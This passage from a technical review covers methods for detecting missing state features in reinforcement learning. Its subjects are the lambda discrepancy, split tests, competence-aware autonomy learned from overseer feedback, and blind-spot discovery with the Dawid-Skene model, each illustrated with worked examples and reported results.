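Split tests examine one candidate feature at a time. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to detect missing information before identifying it. They estimate the value of each observation in two ways and compare the results.

The Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns that the agent received after the observation. The one-step temporal-difference estimate, TD(0), averages the sum of the next reward and the discounted estimated value of the next observation. TD(0) therefore assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant to the future. A parameter λ interpolates between the two methods, from 0 for TD(0) to 1 for Monte Carlo. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between estimates with two values of λ.

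Their main example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability, walks down a corridor and turns up or down at the end. The goal is up after a blue start and down after a red one, but the corridor and the junction look the same in both cases. For simplicity, we set the reward to 1 for the goal and 0 for the wrong turn, without discounting. In a noise version, the starting colour is irrelevant, and each turn gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

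| Maze and policy | Monte Carlo, blue start | Monte Carlo, red start | TD(0), either start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour matters, agent always goes up | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Colour matters, agent goes up two times in three | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Colour matters, agent turns at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward is random, any policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that always goes up at the junction is rewarded half the time in both versions. The value estimates for the two starting colours should differ only in the version where colour matters. TD(0) can't learn this difference because it passes value back through the junction, where both colours look alike, so each start gets the average. Monte Carlo can learn it because it updates the start directly from the outcome.

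If the representation is complete, reward noise alone leaves the discrepancy at zero, because both estimates depend only on expected rewards and have the same solution. Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy when each observation comes from only one hidden state. They also prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost all policies do. The agent that turns at random is an exception, but even a slight preference for one direction would produce a discrepancy.

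These results hold for exact values. With limited data, noise alone creates a gap between the estimates. After 25 runs from the blue square in the noise version, the Monte Carlo average has a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of 0.1 could be due to noise.

The method doesn't work for the delivery robot's doors. If the robot receives its reward immediately and three doors in ten are pull doors regardless of what came before, both estimates equal the overall average. Allen and colleagues note that when hidden states always occur in fixed proportions, the agent can treat them as one state with random outcomes without losing any information its observations could have provided. Memory wouldn't help the robot, but a camera that could see the handle would.

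Where memory does help, an agent can learn what to remember by adjusting its memory to shrink the discrepancy. Allen and colleagues added this aim to a neural network with memory and tested it on four large problems, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited views. In all four, the network learned faster and scored higher than the same type of network without the added aim. In one problem, where a robot collects rock samples, agents without this aim learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved.

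By solving a simple control problem exactly, Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, found that a missing variable can also distort learning itself. A good policy was available to the agent, and its value estimates could represent that policy correctly, but learning still led to a much worse one. The agent treated variation caused by the hidden variable as a feature of its own value estimates. Memory of past observations didn't help, but it did help to look further ahead before relying on the value estimates, which moves learning closer to Monte Carlo methods.

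Other methods check whether history helps predict the next observation. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys formal tests of this kind, which it describes as comparing observations separated by different numbers of steps. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) turns the idea into a score between 0 and 1. One model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the score is the share of the remaining error that earlier steps remove.

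Mysore added sensor noise that persisted from one step to the next and checked whether the score rose as the noise became more persistent. It rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning method, mostly complex ones, and fell in 8 because the first model had learned the pattern that the second was supposed to find. In a separate pole-balancing task with missing information, the score correctly indicated that the agent needed memory, and adding memory restored the lost performance. Like Chrisman's approach, the score is based on observations and not rewards, so a high value doesn't show that the missing information matters for the task.

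### Testing many features

A test at the 5% level finds a difference in one out of twenty cases where none exists. If an agent tests 20 irrelevant features that are independent of one another, the probability of at least one false split is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Remembering earlier steps gives the agent more candidate splits to test. The driving agent's sensors reported eight features. Testing each at the current step and at three earlier steps would make 32 candidates at a single leaf, with an 81% chance of a false split if all were irrelevant and independent. The chance is higher across the whole tree, because the agent tests each of its many leaves.

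Testing the same feature repeatedly has a similar effect. UDM tests after every round and keeps accumulating data until something changes. For a normally distributed average, testing ten times at the 5% level as the data come in raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, each has to pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false split falls back to about 5%. But the agent then needs about 1.9 times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Alternatively, it can test at 5% and retest each feature that passes on fresh data, where a false candidate passes only one time in twenty. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Mysore used to evaluate the 16 combinations, is less strict because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance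 of getting any false finding.

Another safeguard is to undo splits. In the M-shaped maze, UDM at one point made a third copy of the state for the upper squares, then merged it with an existing one. Merging works only if the agent keeps collecting data in both copies.

### Features that matter only together

Suppose a door can swing north or south, and the robot can approach it from either side. A door that swings north is a push door for a robot coming from the south and a pull door for one coming from the north. If doors swing each way equally often and the robot approaches from each side equally often, it succeeds half the time with each swing direction and half the time from each side. Neither the swing direction nor the side of approach predicts the return by itself, but together they predict it perfectly.

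The G algorithm and UDM require each split to show a benefit by itself, so they would never make the first split. U-Tree can find the pair if its fringe is at least two levels deep, since it then tests combinations directly. Brafman and Shani extended the fringe until a node had fewer than ten instances.

Searching combinations of features makes the multiple-testing problem worse. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each pair of yes-or-no features divides the data into four groups. An agent that tests every pair at the 5% level is almost certain to get a false positive, but an agent that corrects for 190 tests may have too little data in each group to detect the real pair.

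The lambda discrepancy can also miss information that depends on a combination of observations. In a maze that Allen and colleagues call Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn, and the correct direction depends on whether they belong to the same family. Each colour alone has an expected return of zero, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Adding one bit of memory with randomly chosen rules almost always made the discrepancy nonzero. If the bit retains some trace of the first colour, the second colour becomes informative.

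Such perfect balance is probably rare outside constructed examples, and the robot can disturb it by changing its routes. If it approaches from the south 60% of the time, it succeeds at 60% of the doors that swing north and 40% of those that swing south. Swing direction alone then predicts return, and once the robot splits its states by swing direction, the side of approach also predicts return.

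## Simulated overseers whose conflicting approvals reveal missing features

Split tests work on approvals as well as on rewards. Competence-aware systems, which Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and co-authors developed between 2020 and 2023, learn from an overseer how much to do unaided. If the overseer's answers in situations that look the same to the robot conflict more than a nearly consistent overseer's would, the robot searches its unused sensor readings for a feature that predicts the answers. Most of the experiments used simulated overseers whose rules the researchers had written, so they could check whether the robot found the features that mattered.

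### Levels of autonomy and the feedback profile

At each step, a competence-aware system chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. In the original version, Basich and colleagues used four levels:

- No autonomy: a person performs the action.
- Verified autonomy: the robot asks first, and the overseer approves or disapproves.
- Supervised autonomy: the robot acts while the overseer watches and can override it.
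- Unsupervised autonomy: the robot acts alone.

The feedback profile, λ(σ | *s*, *a*), is the robot's estimate of the probability of each signal σ (approval, disapproval, override or no feedback) when it takes action *a* in perceived situation *s*. The robot's competence is the level of autonomy that would have the lowest expected cost if the robot knew the true probabilities of the overseer's signals. An overseer who underrates the robot therefore lowers its competence, whatever the robot can physically do. A robot is level-optimal in a situation if its level of autonomy there matches its competence.

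One of the driving simulations in the 2022 journal version by Basich and colleagues assigns a penalty of 10 points when a person takes full control, 1 point for supervision, 10 points for an override, and none when the system acts alone. Suppose the delivery robot faces the same penalties and three doors in ten are pull doors. If it can't tell the handles apart, supervision at every door averages 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 points per door. If it can, it opens the push doors alone and leaves the pull doors to a person, which averages 0.3 × 10 = 3 points because no door needs supervision.

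A robot with a fixed set of features can still learn a lot from feedback. In the original campus delivery simulation, Basich and colleagues found that the robot needed about 275 feedback signals to become almost fully level-optimal when it repeated the same delivery, and about 375 when deliveries varied. On the repeated delivery, it asked for approval before 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By the 150th episode, it never asked for approval, performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person.

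### Consistent overseers and indiscriminate states

The definition of a consistent overseer changed between papers. In the original, the overseer answers two identical queries differently with probability at most ε, so ε is small. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) instead defines an ε-consistent overseer as one who gives the correct signal with probability at least ε, so ε is large. The journal version keeps this definition. An overseer who is right 95% of the time and otherwise gives the opposite answer has an ε of 0.095 under the original definition, because two answers differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, and an ε of 0.95 under the later one.

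"Correct" means correct given the features that the overseer uses, which may include some that the robot doesn't. A perceived situation is an indiscriminate state if, for at least one action, the robot can't predict any signal confidently:

$$\lambda(\sigma \mid s,a) \le 1-\delta \quad\text{for every signal } \sigma.$$

The designers must choose the tolerance δ to lie between *e*, the overseer's error rate, and 1 − 1/|Σ|, where |Σ| is the number of possible signals. If δ were below *e*, the robot would flag every situation, because even a complete set of features predicts the overseer's answer with a probability of only 1 − *e*. If δ were above 1 − 1/|Σ|, the robot would never flag any, because the most likely signal always has a probability of at least 1/|Σ|.

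In their 2020 workshop paper on the campus robot, Basich and colleagues set δ to 0.95, although their own range ends at 0.75 for four signals. The 2021 paper gives the same value. A tolerance of 0.95 would flag a situation only if all four signals had probabilities of 5% or less, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1. Since the simulated robots did find indiscriminate states, 0.95 is probably the required confidence, 1 − δ, which would make the tolerance 0.05.

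A discriminator is any set of unused features that improves the feedback profile's predictions by at least a chosen amount, α.

### The refinement algorithm

The method for adding features is called iterative state space refinement. In the journal version, each round has seven steps:

1. The robot lists the indiscriminate states, leaving out those whose conflicts a consistent overseer could plausibly have produced.
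2. It picks one of them at random.
3. It divides its stored feedback into a training set and a validation set.
4. It ranks the unused features by how well they predict the feedback in the chosen state, with a penalty for features that duplicate one another.
5. For each leading candidate, it trains a new feedback profile that includes the candidate.
6. It selects the profile with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient on the validation set.
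7. It adds the feature if that coefficient is positive and at least 0.2 higher than the current profile's.

The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions no better than chance. It suits lopsided feedback better than accuracy does, because a profile that always predicts approval at closed doors is right 70% of the time but has a coefficient of 0 by convention. Adding the type of handle raises the coefficient to 1 in the context world and to 0.76 in the mixed building, where a quarter of the doors are pull doors and the overseer errs 10% of the time. It doesn't change the coefficient in the noise world, where the refusals are unrelated to the handles.

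Most of the separation of noise from context therefore happens in step 7. A useless feature can still pass by chance. If the current profile scores 0, the feature's coefficient varies around 0 with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*n* for *n* validation labels. It exceeds the 0.2 threshold about 14% of the time with 30 validation labels and about 2% of the time with 100.

When the robot adds a feature, it only has to predict where the overseer would let it act alone. It doesn't have to relearn how doors or roads work, because Basich and colleagues assume that its model of the world is accurate in those situations. The refinement uses only feedback that the overseer has already given during the robot's work.

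They also remark that adding a discriminator never makes a predictable state indiscriminate. This is true only because the old state ceases to exist. Suppose the required confidence is 95%, and the overseer approves 96% of requests at closed doors. That rate could arise if one door in ten is red, and the overseer approves 60% of requests at red doors and all requests at other doors. Splitting the state by colour then produces a new, indiscriminate state for red doors, which usefully exposes a conflict that the average had hidden. The workshop paper's definition of a discriminator would have ruled out this split.

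### How much conflict is too much

Step 1 guards against flagging a state by chance. For each possible correct signal, the robot computes the probability that a consistent overseer would give the state's labels. It flags the state only if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold. The pseudocode in both the 2021 paper and the journal version follows this rule, but the text in both reverses the inequality, which would restrict the search to states that look like ordinary noise.

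The probability of the exact labels is a poor measure, because it shrinks as data accumulate. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, the most likely number of errors in 30 labels is 3, which has a probability of 0.24. In 3,000 labels, the most likely number is 300, but its probability is only 0.024. A fixed threshold would eventually flag perfectly ordinary feedback. The probability of at least as many errors as the robot observed, called a binomial tail, avoids this:

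$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ errors in } n) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,e^{\,j}(1-e)^{n-j}.$$

For the closed doors, the best case for a consistent overseer is that yes is always right and every refusal is an error. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate:

| Assumed error rate | 9 or more refusals in 30 | 2 or more refusals in 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.08 |
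| 20% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.05 and an assumed error rate of 10%, the robot flags the closed doors after 9 refusals in 30 requests. It doesn't flag them after 2 in 5, although the refusal rate is higher, because five answers are too little evidence. If its designers assume an error rate of 30%, it doesn't flag the doors in either case. With 9 refusals in 30, it stops flagging them when the assumed error rate reaches about 17%.

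The guard therefore relies on the designers' assumption about the overseer's error rate to decide whether to search for missing features. The proof that anonymous labels can't separate noise from context still applies. If the assumed rate is too low, the robot wastes effort searching for features that don't exist, though step 7 should reject most of what it finds. If the rate is too high, the robot never searches, even when features are missing.

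Even with the right error rate, the guard can miss any context that occurs no more often than the expected errors, however dangerous that context is. Suppose the overseer never errs at closed doors but refuses 3 requests in 30 because those doors have alarms. An overseer with a 10% error rate would make at least 3 errors in 30 about 59% of the time, so the robot treats the refusals as ordinary mistakes.

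### The campus robot and its misleading features

In the 2020 workshop paper's refinement experiment, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus, crossing streets and opening doors. At first it represented only the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open or closed. The simulated overseer also considered the visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door, and whether the door opened by pushing or pulling. The overseer gave a random signal 5% of the time. If the random choice was between yes and no, half of these signals were right by chance, so the true error rate was 2.5%.

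Basich and colleagues also gave the robot misleading features. In one building, the colour of each door matched its size perfectly, so data from that building alone could not show which of the two the overseer cared about. The robot could separate them only because colour and size didn't match elsewhere on campus. Similarly, one-way and two-way streets matched good and poor visibility, with one exception.

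When deliveries varied, the robot added the right features and became almost fully level-optimal, while a robot that couldn't add features improved by only a few percentage points. On a single repeated route, the robot that couldn't add features stayed below 40% level-optimal in the situations it visited. It was more than 40 points behind the robot that could, even though it received over 100 more feedback signals.

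But the single-route robot never found the missing feature, crosswalk visibility, because it used only one crosswalk, where visibility was always the same. A feature that never varies can't explain differences in feedback. More deliveries on that route would not have helped, because the robot needed to cross where visibility was different.

The 2021 paper added the time of day and ran 200 episodes with random deliveries. The overseer also considered how many pedestrians were about, which the robot couldn't sense. The robot added door size, push or pull, visibility and time of day, and used time of day as a stand-in for pedestrian traffic. It ended up level-optimal in almost all situations and in over 90% of those it visited. The overall figure started at about 93%, because most places on campus have no obstacle, so the robot's need for feedback is a better sign of learning. That need began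 to level off by the end, while the robot without refinement kept needing feedback at a constant rate.

Basich and colleagues had warned that a feature that merely accompanies the real cause can mislead the robot when the two don't occur together. Time of day carries this risk, because a robot that learns to wait for help at noon will also wait at noon during the holidays, when the campus is empty.

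The researchers also tested the idea on a small physical robot, a TurtleBot3, in a set of rooms with push and pull doors. It first took the shortest route and needed help at a pull door. After adding door type as a feature, it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it couldn't yet tell whether the overseer objected to all pull doors or only to that one. A second refusal settled the question, and the robot switched to a longer route with only push doors. The demonstration shows that two refusals can be enough when the robot tests the right alternative, but it involved only one robot and one layout.

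### Cautious, conscientious and rushed overseers

The journal version tests refinement in two driving simulations. In one, a car plans routes through a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. In the other, the car must drive into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle blocking its own lane. It can stop, edge out to see better, or go.

The car's sensors already recorded some features that its planner ignored: whether another vehicle was behind it, whether it had been waiting, whether it was day or night, and the weather. In the route simulation, it also recorded vehicles to its left and right. None of these affected how well the car could drive. They affected only the simulated overseers:

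- The cautious overseer takes over in snow, or in rain at night. In the route simulation this applies only to some manoeuvres, except that on snowy nights the overseer does all the driving.
- The conscientious overseer takes over when the car is holding up a vehicle behind it.
- The rushed overseer, who appears only in the obstacle simulation, takes over when the car waits too long or fails to use its right of way.

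The conscientious overseer, like the person described earlier, takes over when cars are queuing behind. If vehicles trail the car on half of its trips and the car does not represent them, it records a 50% override rate when it stops for an oncoming vehicle, even though stopping is safe and correct. Once the car represents the trailing vehicles, it can predict the overrides.

Basich and colleagues report that, with both overseers in the route simulation, refinement made the car fully level-optimal in the situations it visited and added only features the overseer used. With each of the three overseers in the obstacle simulation, the car became fully or almost fully level-optimal in the situations it visited after fewer than 50 feedback signals.

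Without refinement, the car in the obstacle simulation learned to hand over full control in many situations. That was right on snowy nights with the cautious overseer but wrong on sunny days. A car under full human control receives neither approvals nor overrides, so in the later episodes it received no new signals that could have corrected the mistake.

Noise alone has a milder effect. In a separate test of the route simulation with no missing features, the car reached full level-optimality in every reachable situation even when the overseer was only 80% consistent. It needed about twice as many signals, however, as with an overseer who was 90% or 100% consistent. An overseer who began at 60% and became more consistent with each trip required few extra signals.

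Level-optimality measures how well the car's use of autonomy matches what its overseer allows, not how much the car could safely do. The researchers explain the cautious overseer's behaviour by saying that bad weather makes it harder to judge what the car is doing, as in the dark corridor example. The car learns to give up control in snow and scores 100% for doing so, although snow has no effect on its driving in the simulation. The algorithm treats snow and a trailing vehicle the same way because both predict overrides, even though overrides prompted by a trailing vehicle can reflect a real preference about how the car should drive.

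### Override data from two real drivers

The only data from real overseers come from the two safety drivers mentioned earlier. Their prototype car could drive under supervision or hand over control, and they overrode it by braking or accelerating. The journal version reports how strongly each of the car's eleven features correlates with each of three types of override. It doesn't name the features. The table below gives some of the more telling results:

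| Feature and override type | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature 4, type 1 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| Feature 5, type 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |
| Feature 3, type 2 | 0.267 | −0.197 |
| Feature 1, type 2 | −0.146 | 0.255 |
| Feature 11, type 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |

Basich and colleagues infer from the differences between the drivers that no single feedback profile fits everyone. They also state that no correlation is beyond ±0.4, which they take as a sign of how hard it is for experts to list every feature that people use. The second driver's results include two exceptions, −0.549 and −0.410, but even the stronger one accounts for only about 30% of the variance in that type of override.

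Low correlations don't show that a feature is missing. Even if the car's feature set includes the one feature that determines whether an override is right, the correlation is only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 when that feature is present half the time and the driver errs 30% of the time. Rare overrides also keep correlations low. If a feature is present half the time, and overrides happen only when it is present and on 5% of all occasions, the correlation is just 0.23. Features that matter only in combination can each have a correlation of zero. The data are therefore consistent with missing context, with noise, and with a complete set of features that the analysis examined one at a time.

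The differences between the drivers are more informative, but they could have other explanations. The drivers may have met different roads, weather or traffic, which only a crossed design could rule out. The differences could also be due to chance. With 50 observations per driver, a gap as large as the earlier example, between 0.29 and −0.04, would occur about 10% of the time even if the drivers were identical. The agreement on features 4 and 5 suggests that a shared profile could at least be a starting point.

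### What the convergence proof requires

The journal version contains a proof that refinement eventually removes every indiscriminate state for good. The proof assumes that the overseer is consistent and has fixed habits, that the robot keeps receiving feedback on every action in every situation, and that the robot can record every feature the overseer uses.

The last assumption matters most. In the simulations it was true by design, except for pedestrian traffic, because the overseers' rules used the robot's own features. If the delivery robot has no sensor to detect a handle, the closed doors will remain indiscriminate. Each new round of the algorithm then risks validating a useless feature or accepting an unreliable proxy in place of the real cause.

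The robot's success can reduce the feedback it gets. It saves money by asking less often and by avoiding places where it needs help, so it gathers little evidence in those places.

The proof also assumes that when a state is indiscriminate, some of the missing features will qualify as a discriminator, but the algorithm's threshold can prevent this. A discriminator has to improve predictions by at least α, and the experiments required a gain of 0.2 in the Matthews coefficient. Since the coefficient can't exceed 1, a profile that already scores above 0.8 can't improve enough to pass. A robot that predicts feedback well in most places could therefore fail to find the feature that explains conflicting feedback about one door. The 2021 paper required a gain of only 0.05, explaining that stricter rules might miss features that affect a small part of the robot's world.

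The ranking step can also fail. In the workshop paper, Basich and colleagues argue that the features an overseer uses will always correlate with the feedback at least as strongly as any others. This isn't true of a door's swing direction and the robot's side of approach, which predict the outcome only when combined. In the journal version, the robot can test sets of features, and Basich and colleagues suggest starting with small sets. Eight unused features form 255 possible sets, and 20 form more than a million.

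When a state remains indiscriminate and no feature passes validation, the robot still can't tell whether the overseer is less consistent than the robot's designers assumed or the missing variable is one the robot can't record. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns robots that learn from physical corrections, lists this distinction as a problem for future work. Human input may be hard for such a robot to explain because its features are wrong or because its model of human error is wrong. The more recent methods in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) detect which features a person's demonstrations left unclear and then request feedback about them.

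### When the overseer's own state is the missing feature

Refinement searches for features of the robot's surroundings, but the overseer's condition can also explain conflicting answers. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) responds to criticism that the original model treats the human as a single, unchanging and perfectly consistent authority. Its extended system represents who is on duty and whether that person is, for example, busy, tired or working over a poor connection.

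In one example, a robot needs remote help to cross icy ground. An expert can steer it across but an apprentice can't, and each is on duty half the time. A system that doesn't distinguish them learns that operators succeed about half the time on ice. It therefore always chooses a safer destination with a smaller reward, even when the expert is on duty.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the extended system in a simulation where a drone photographs four sites with help from an operator who may be available, partly available or busy. The extended system became fully level-optimal, while the original stopped improving at 78%. In a separate comparison, where both systems knew the operators' behaviour in advance, the extended system had a human cost of 24 points and a total reward of 188, compared with 144 and 116 for the original.

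In their second simulation, of delivery vehicles, the amount of overseer noise depends on context. A remote operator is 80% consistent over a stable connection and 70% over an unstable one. The original system asked operators for help about twice as often as the extended one. Its level-optimality in the actions it took fell as low as 70% when the weather, time of day and demand varied between trips, but eventually reached 100% when they stayed fixed, which suggests that the changing context was the main obstacle.

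The extended system receives the operator's state as an input, so it doesn't have to discover that the state matters. Designers could combine the two methods by including the operator's identity and workload among the unused features searched during refinement. They would still need a way to measure fatigue or distraction, which people don't always report.

The timing of feedback can also create apparent conflicts. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extends the learning model to proactive feedback, which people give in response to what they expect the system to do next. For example, a passenger may brake because of a junction ahead. If the car links the override to the empty stretch of road it is on, it will record that the passenger rejected an action they had no objection to.

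## Label-noise models used to find blind spots

A delivery robot with no way to sense handles can't add the feature that would explain its overseer's refusals at closed doors. It can still learn that closed doors are risky and ask for help there. To do this, it must estimate how likely each situation it perceives is to be a blind spot, meaning that the situation includes at least one case where the robot's chosen action is unacceptable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) estimates this from conflicting feedback, using a method that statisticians had developed for errors in medical records.

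### The Dawid-Skene model

Several people may record different answers about the same patient, and often nobody knows which is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a model that estimates each observer's error rates anyway. It assumes that every item has one hidden true label. Each observer's error rates form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label that lists the probabilities of the labels the observer might give.

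Ramakrishnan and colleagues used one matrix for all their feedback. The items are perceived situations, and the true labels are "safe" and "blind spot":

| True label | Probability of approval | Probability of refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1 − *s* | *s* |
| Blind spot | 1 − *b* | *b* |

A third unknown, α, is the share of situations that are blind spots. If the true labels were known, counting would give all three numbers. If the three numbers were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations:

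1. Start by setting each situation's probability of being a blind spot to its share of refusals.
2. Set α to the average of these probabilities. Estimate *b* and *s* by counting refusals, with each situation divided between the two rows according to its current probability.
3. Recalculate the probability for each situation, using its *y* approvals and *n* refusals:

$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{\alpha\, b^{n}(1-b)^{y}}{\alpha\, b^{n}(1-b)^{y} + (1-\alpha)\, s^{n}(1-s)^{y}}.$$

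4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the delivery robot has five verdicts on each of three situations:

| Perceived situation | Approvals | Refusals | Starting probability | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open doorway | 5 | 0 | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Lift | 4 | 1 | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Closed door | 2 | 3 | 60% | 74% | 93% |

The starting probabilities add up to 0.8, so α is 0.8/3, or 0.27. The blind-spot row gets 5 × 0.8 = 4 of the 15 labels. It also gets 0.2 × 1 refusals from the lift and 0.6 × 3 from the closed door, for a total of 2, so *b* is 2/4, or 50%. The safe row gets the other 11 labels and the other 2 refusals, so *s* is 2/11, or 18%. For the closed door, the blind-spot term in step 3 is 0.00833 and the safe term is 0.00295, so the probability that it is a blind spot is 74%.

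Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and the lift's probability is indeed still rising after four rounds.

The model finds blind spots by comparing refusal rates across situations. If the robot had met only closed doors, it would have had a single rate and nothing to compare it with. The model assumes that all blind spots share one refusal rate and all safe situations share another. The proofs about anonymous labels don't assume this kind of link between situations. Even with this assumption, the model fits the data equally well if the names of the two groups are swapped. The starting values determine which group is labeled as blind spots, by giving situations with more refusals higher initial probabilities of being blind spots.

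### Correct verdicts that mislead

The learners in the 2018 paper train in a simulator that lacks some features of the real world. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) describes a driverless car whose sensors can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. The car drives alongside large white vehicles many times without objection from the overseer. Once, the vehicle is an ambulance, and the overseer objects because the car doesn't pull over.

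All those verdicts are correct. But the learner has to determine whether the perceived situation includes any unacceptable case, and as answers to that question, all the approvals are wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. It is the effect of missing context on a learner that judges the perceived situation as a whole, and despite its name, it is unrelated to overseer noise.

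Their other type, action mismatch noise, arises when the learner watches the overseer do the task instead of receiving verdicts on its own actions. The learner records a refusal whenever the overseer does something other than what the learner had planned. If the overseer takes the left corridor and the robot would have taken the right one, the robot records a refusal even if both lead to the same office. Action mismatch noise therefore puts refusals in safe situations, the opposite error from state representation noise, which puts approvals in blind spots.

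A majority vote handles the first type badly. Matheson explains that it would label a situation safe if nine in ten verdicts were "acceptable", and that because unacceptable actions are rare, the learner would end up labeling everything safe.

When the overseer judges the learner's own actions, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix the safe row of the confusion matrix at 100% approvals and 0% refusals. If a perceived situation is safe, the action is acceptable in every real situation behind it, so an overseer who never errs has nothing to refuse. With *s* at zero, a single refusal raises the probability of a blind spot to 1. A run of *y* approvals without a refusal gives

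$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{\alpha(1-b)^{y}}{\alpha(1-b)^{y} + 1-\alpha}.$$

If 20% of situations are blind spots and the overseer refuses on 10% of visits to them, the probability that a situation is a blind spot falls to 8% after ten approvals and 1% after thirty. It never reaches zero, because an ambulance could still appear on the next visit. With action mismatches, safe situations also produce refusals, so the algorithm has to estimate both rows.

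The algorithm produces estimates only for situations where the learner has feedback. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to extend the estimates to other situations. This relies on blind spots being correlated with features the learner represents. For example, a car that can't recognise ambulances might still learn that its blind spots involve large vehicles.

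### The Catcher and FlappyBird experiments

The researchers tested the method on modified versions of two video games. In Catcher, the learner moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen and, in training, gets more points the closer it is to a falling fruit. In the "real" version, some fruits on the right-hand side are bad, but the learner can't tell them from good ones. It should move away from the bad fruits and loses 100 points for being directly underneath one.

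The overseer was a second agent that had learned the real version of the game. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted actions that were not much worse. The learner received feedback at randomly chosen states, from demonstrations, or from corrections, in which the overseer watched the learner act and interrupted unacceptable actions. In the reviewed demonstrations, the overseer also marked which of the learner's actions would have been acceptable where they differed from its own.

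The table shows F1 scores for predicting blind spots. F1 combines the share of blind spots that the learner finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. "Seen" states are those with feedback.

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdicts at random states | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Mismatches at random states | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
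| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches only | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are less impressive than they look because the simulated overseer never errs. One refusal therefore proves a blind spot, and the learner needs only enough random samples to include a bad case in each blind spot. Scores are lower with the lenient overseer because there are fewer blind spots to learn from.

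No person would give feedback at random states, however, and the more realistic forms did much worse because they covered too few of the states that matter. A skilled demonstrator keeps away from bad fruits, so the learner gets no feedback about standing near one. A strict overseer who corrects every deviation steers the learner along much the same path. A lenient overseer interrupts only when the danger is serious, which lets the learner get closer and explains why corrections score higher with a lenient overseer (0.636) than with a strict one (0.478).

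Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the Dawid-Skene algorithm with majority voting only on feedback with action mismatches, where a simple rule such as "any refusal means a blind spot" fails. With feedback from random states, the algorithm did much better than majority voting, which labeled most situations safe. With demonstrations from a lenient overseer, the two methods did equally well.

The purpose of finding blind spots is to know when to ask. In FlappyBird, the learner steers a bird between pipes and has learned to fly high on the approach. In the real version, some pipes are copper, which the learner can't detect, and flying high near these costs 100 points. The learner followed its usual policy but asked the overseer what to do whenever it predicted a blind spot:

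| Learner | Reward, strict | Queries, strict | Reward, lenient | Queries, lenient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations with review | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches only | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

After receiving corrections from the lenient overseer, the learner asked at 14% of steps and closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. It still lost a great deal, so the method reduces serious errors but falls far short of eliminating them.

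Reviewing the demonstrations with the lenient overseer made the learner do worse than it did without the review. The review correctly showed that the learner's early deviations from the demonstrated route were acceptable, so the learner stopped asking at those points. It then flew high towards copper pipes, where the demonstrator had never gone and the learner had no feedback. Without the review, the learner asked at every deviation, and this excessive caution prevented some of these problems.

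### Finding the wrong two groups

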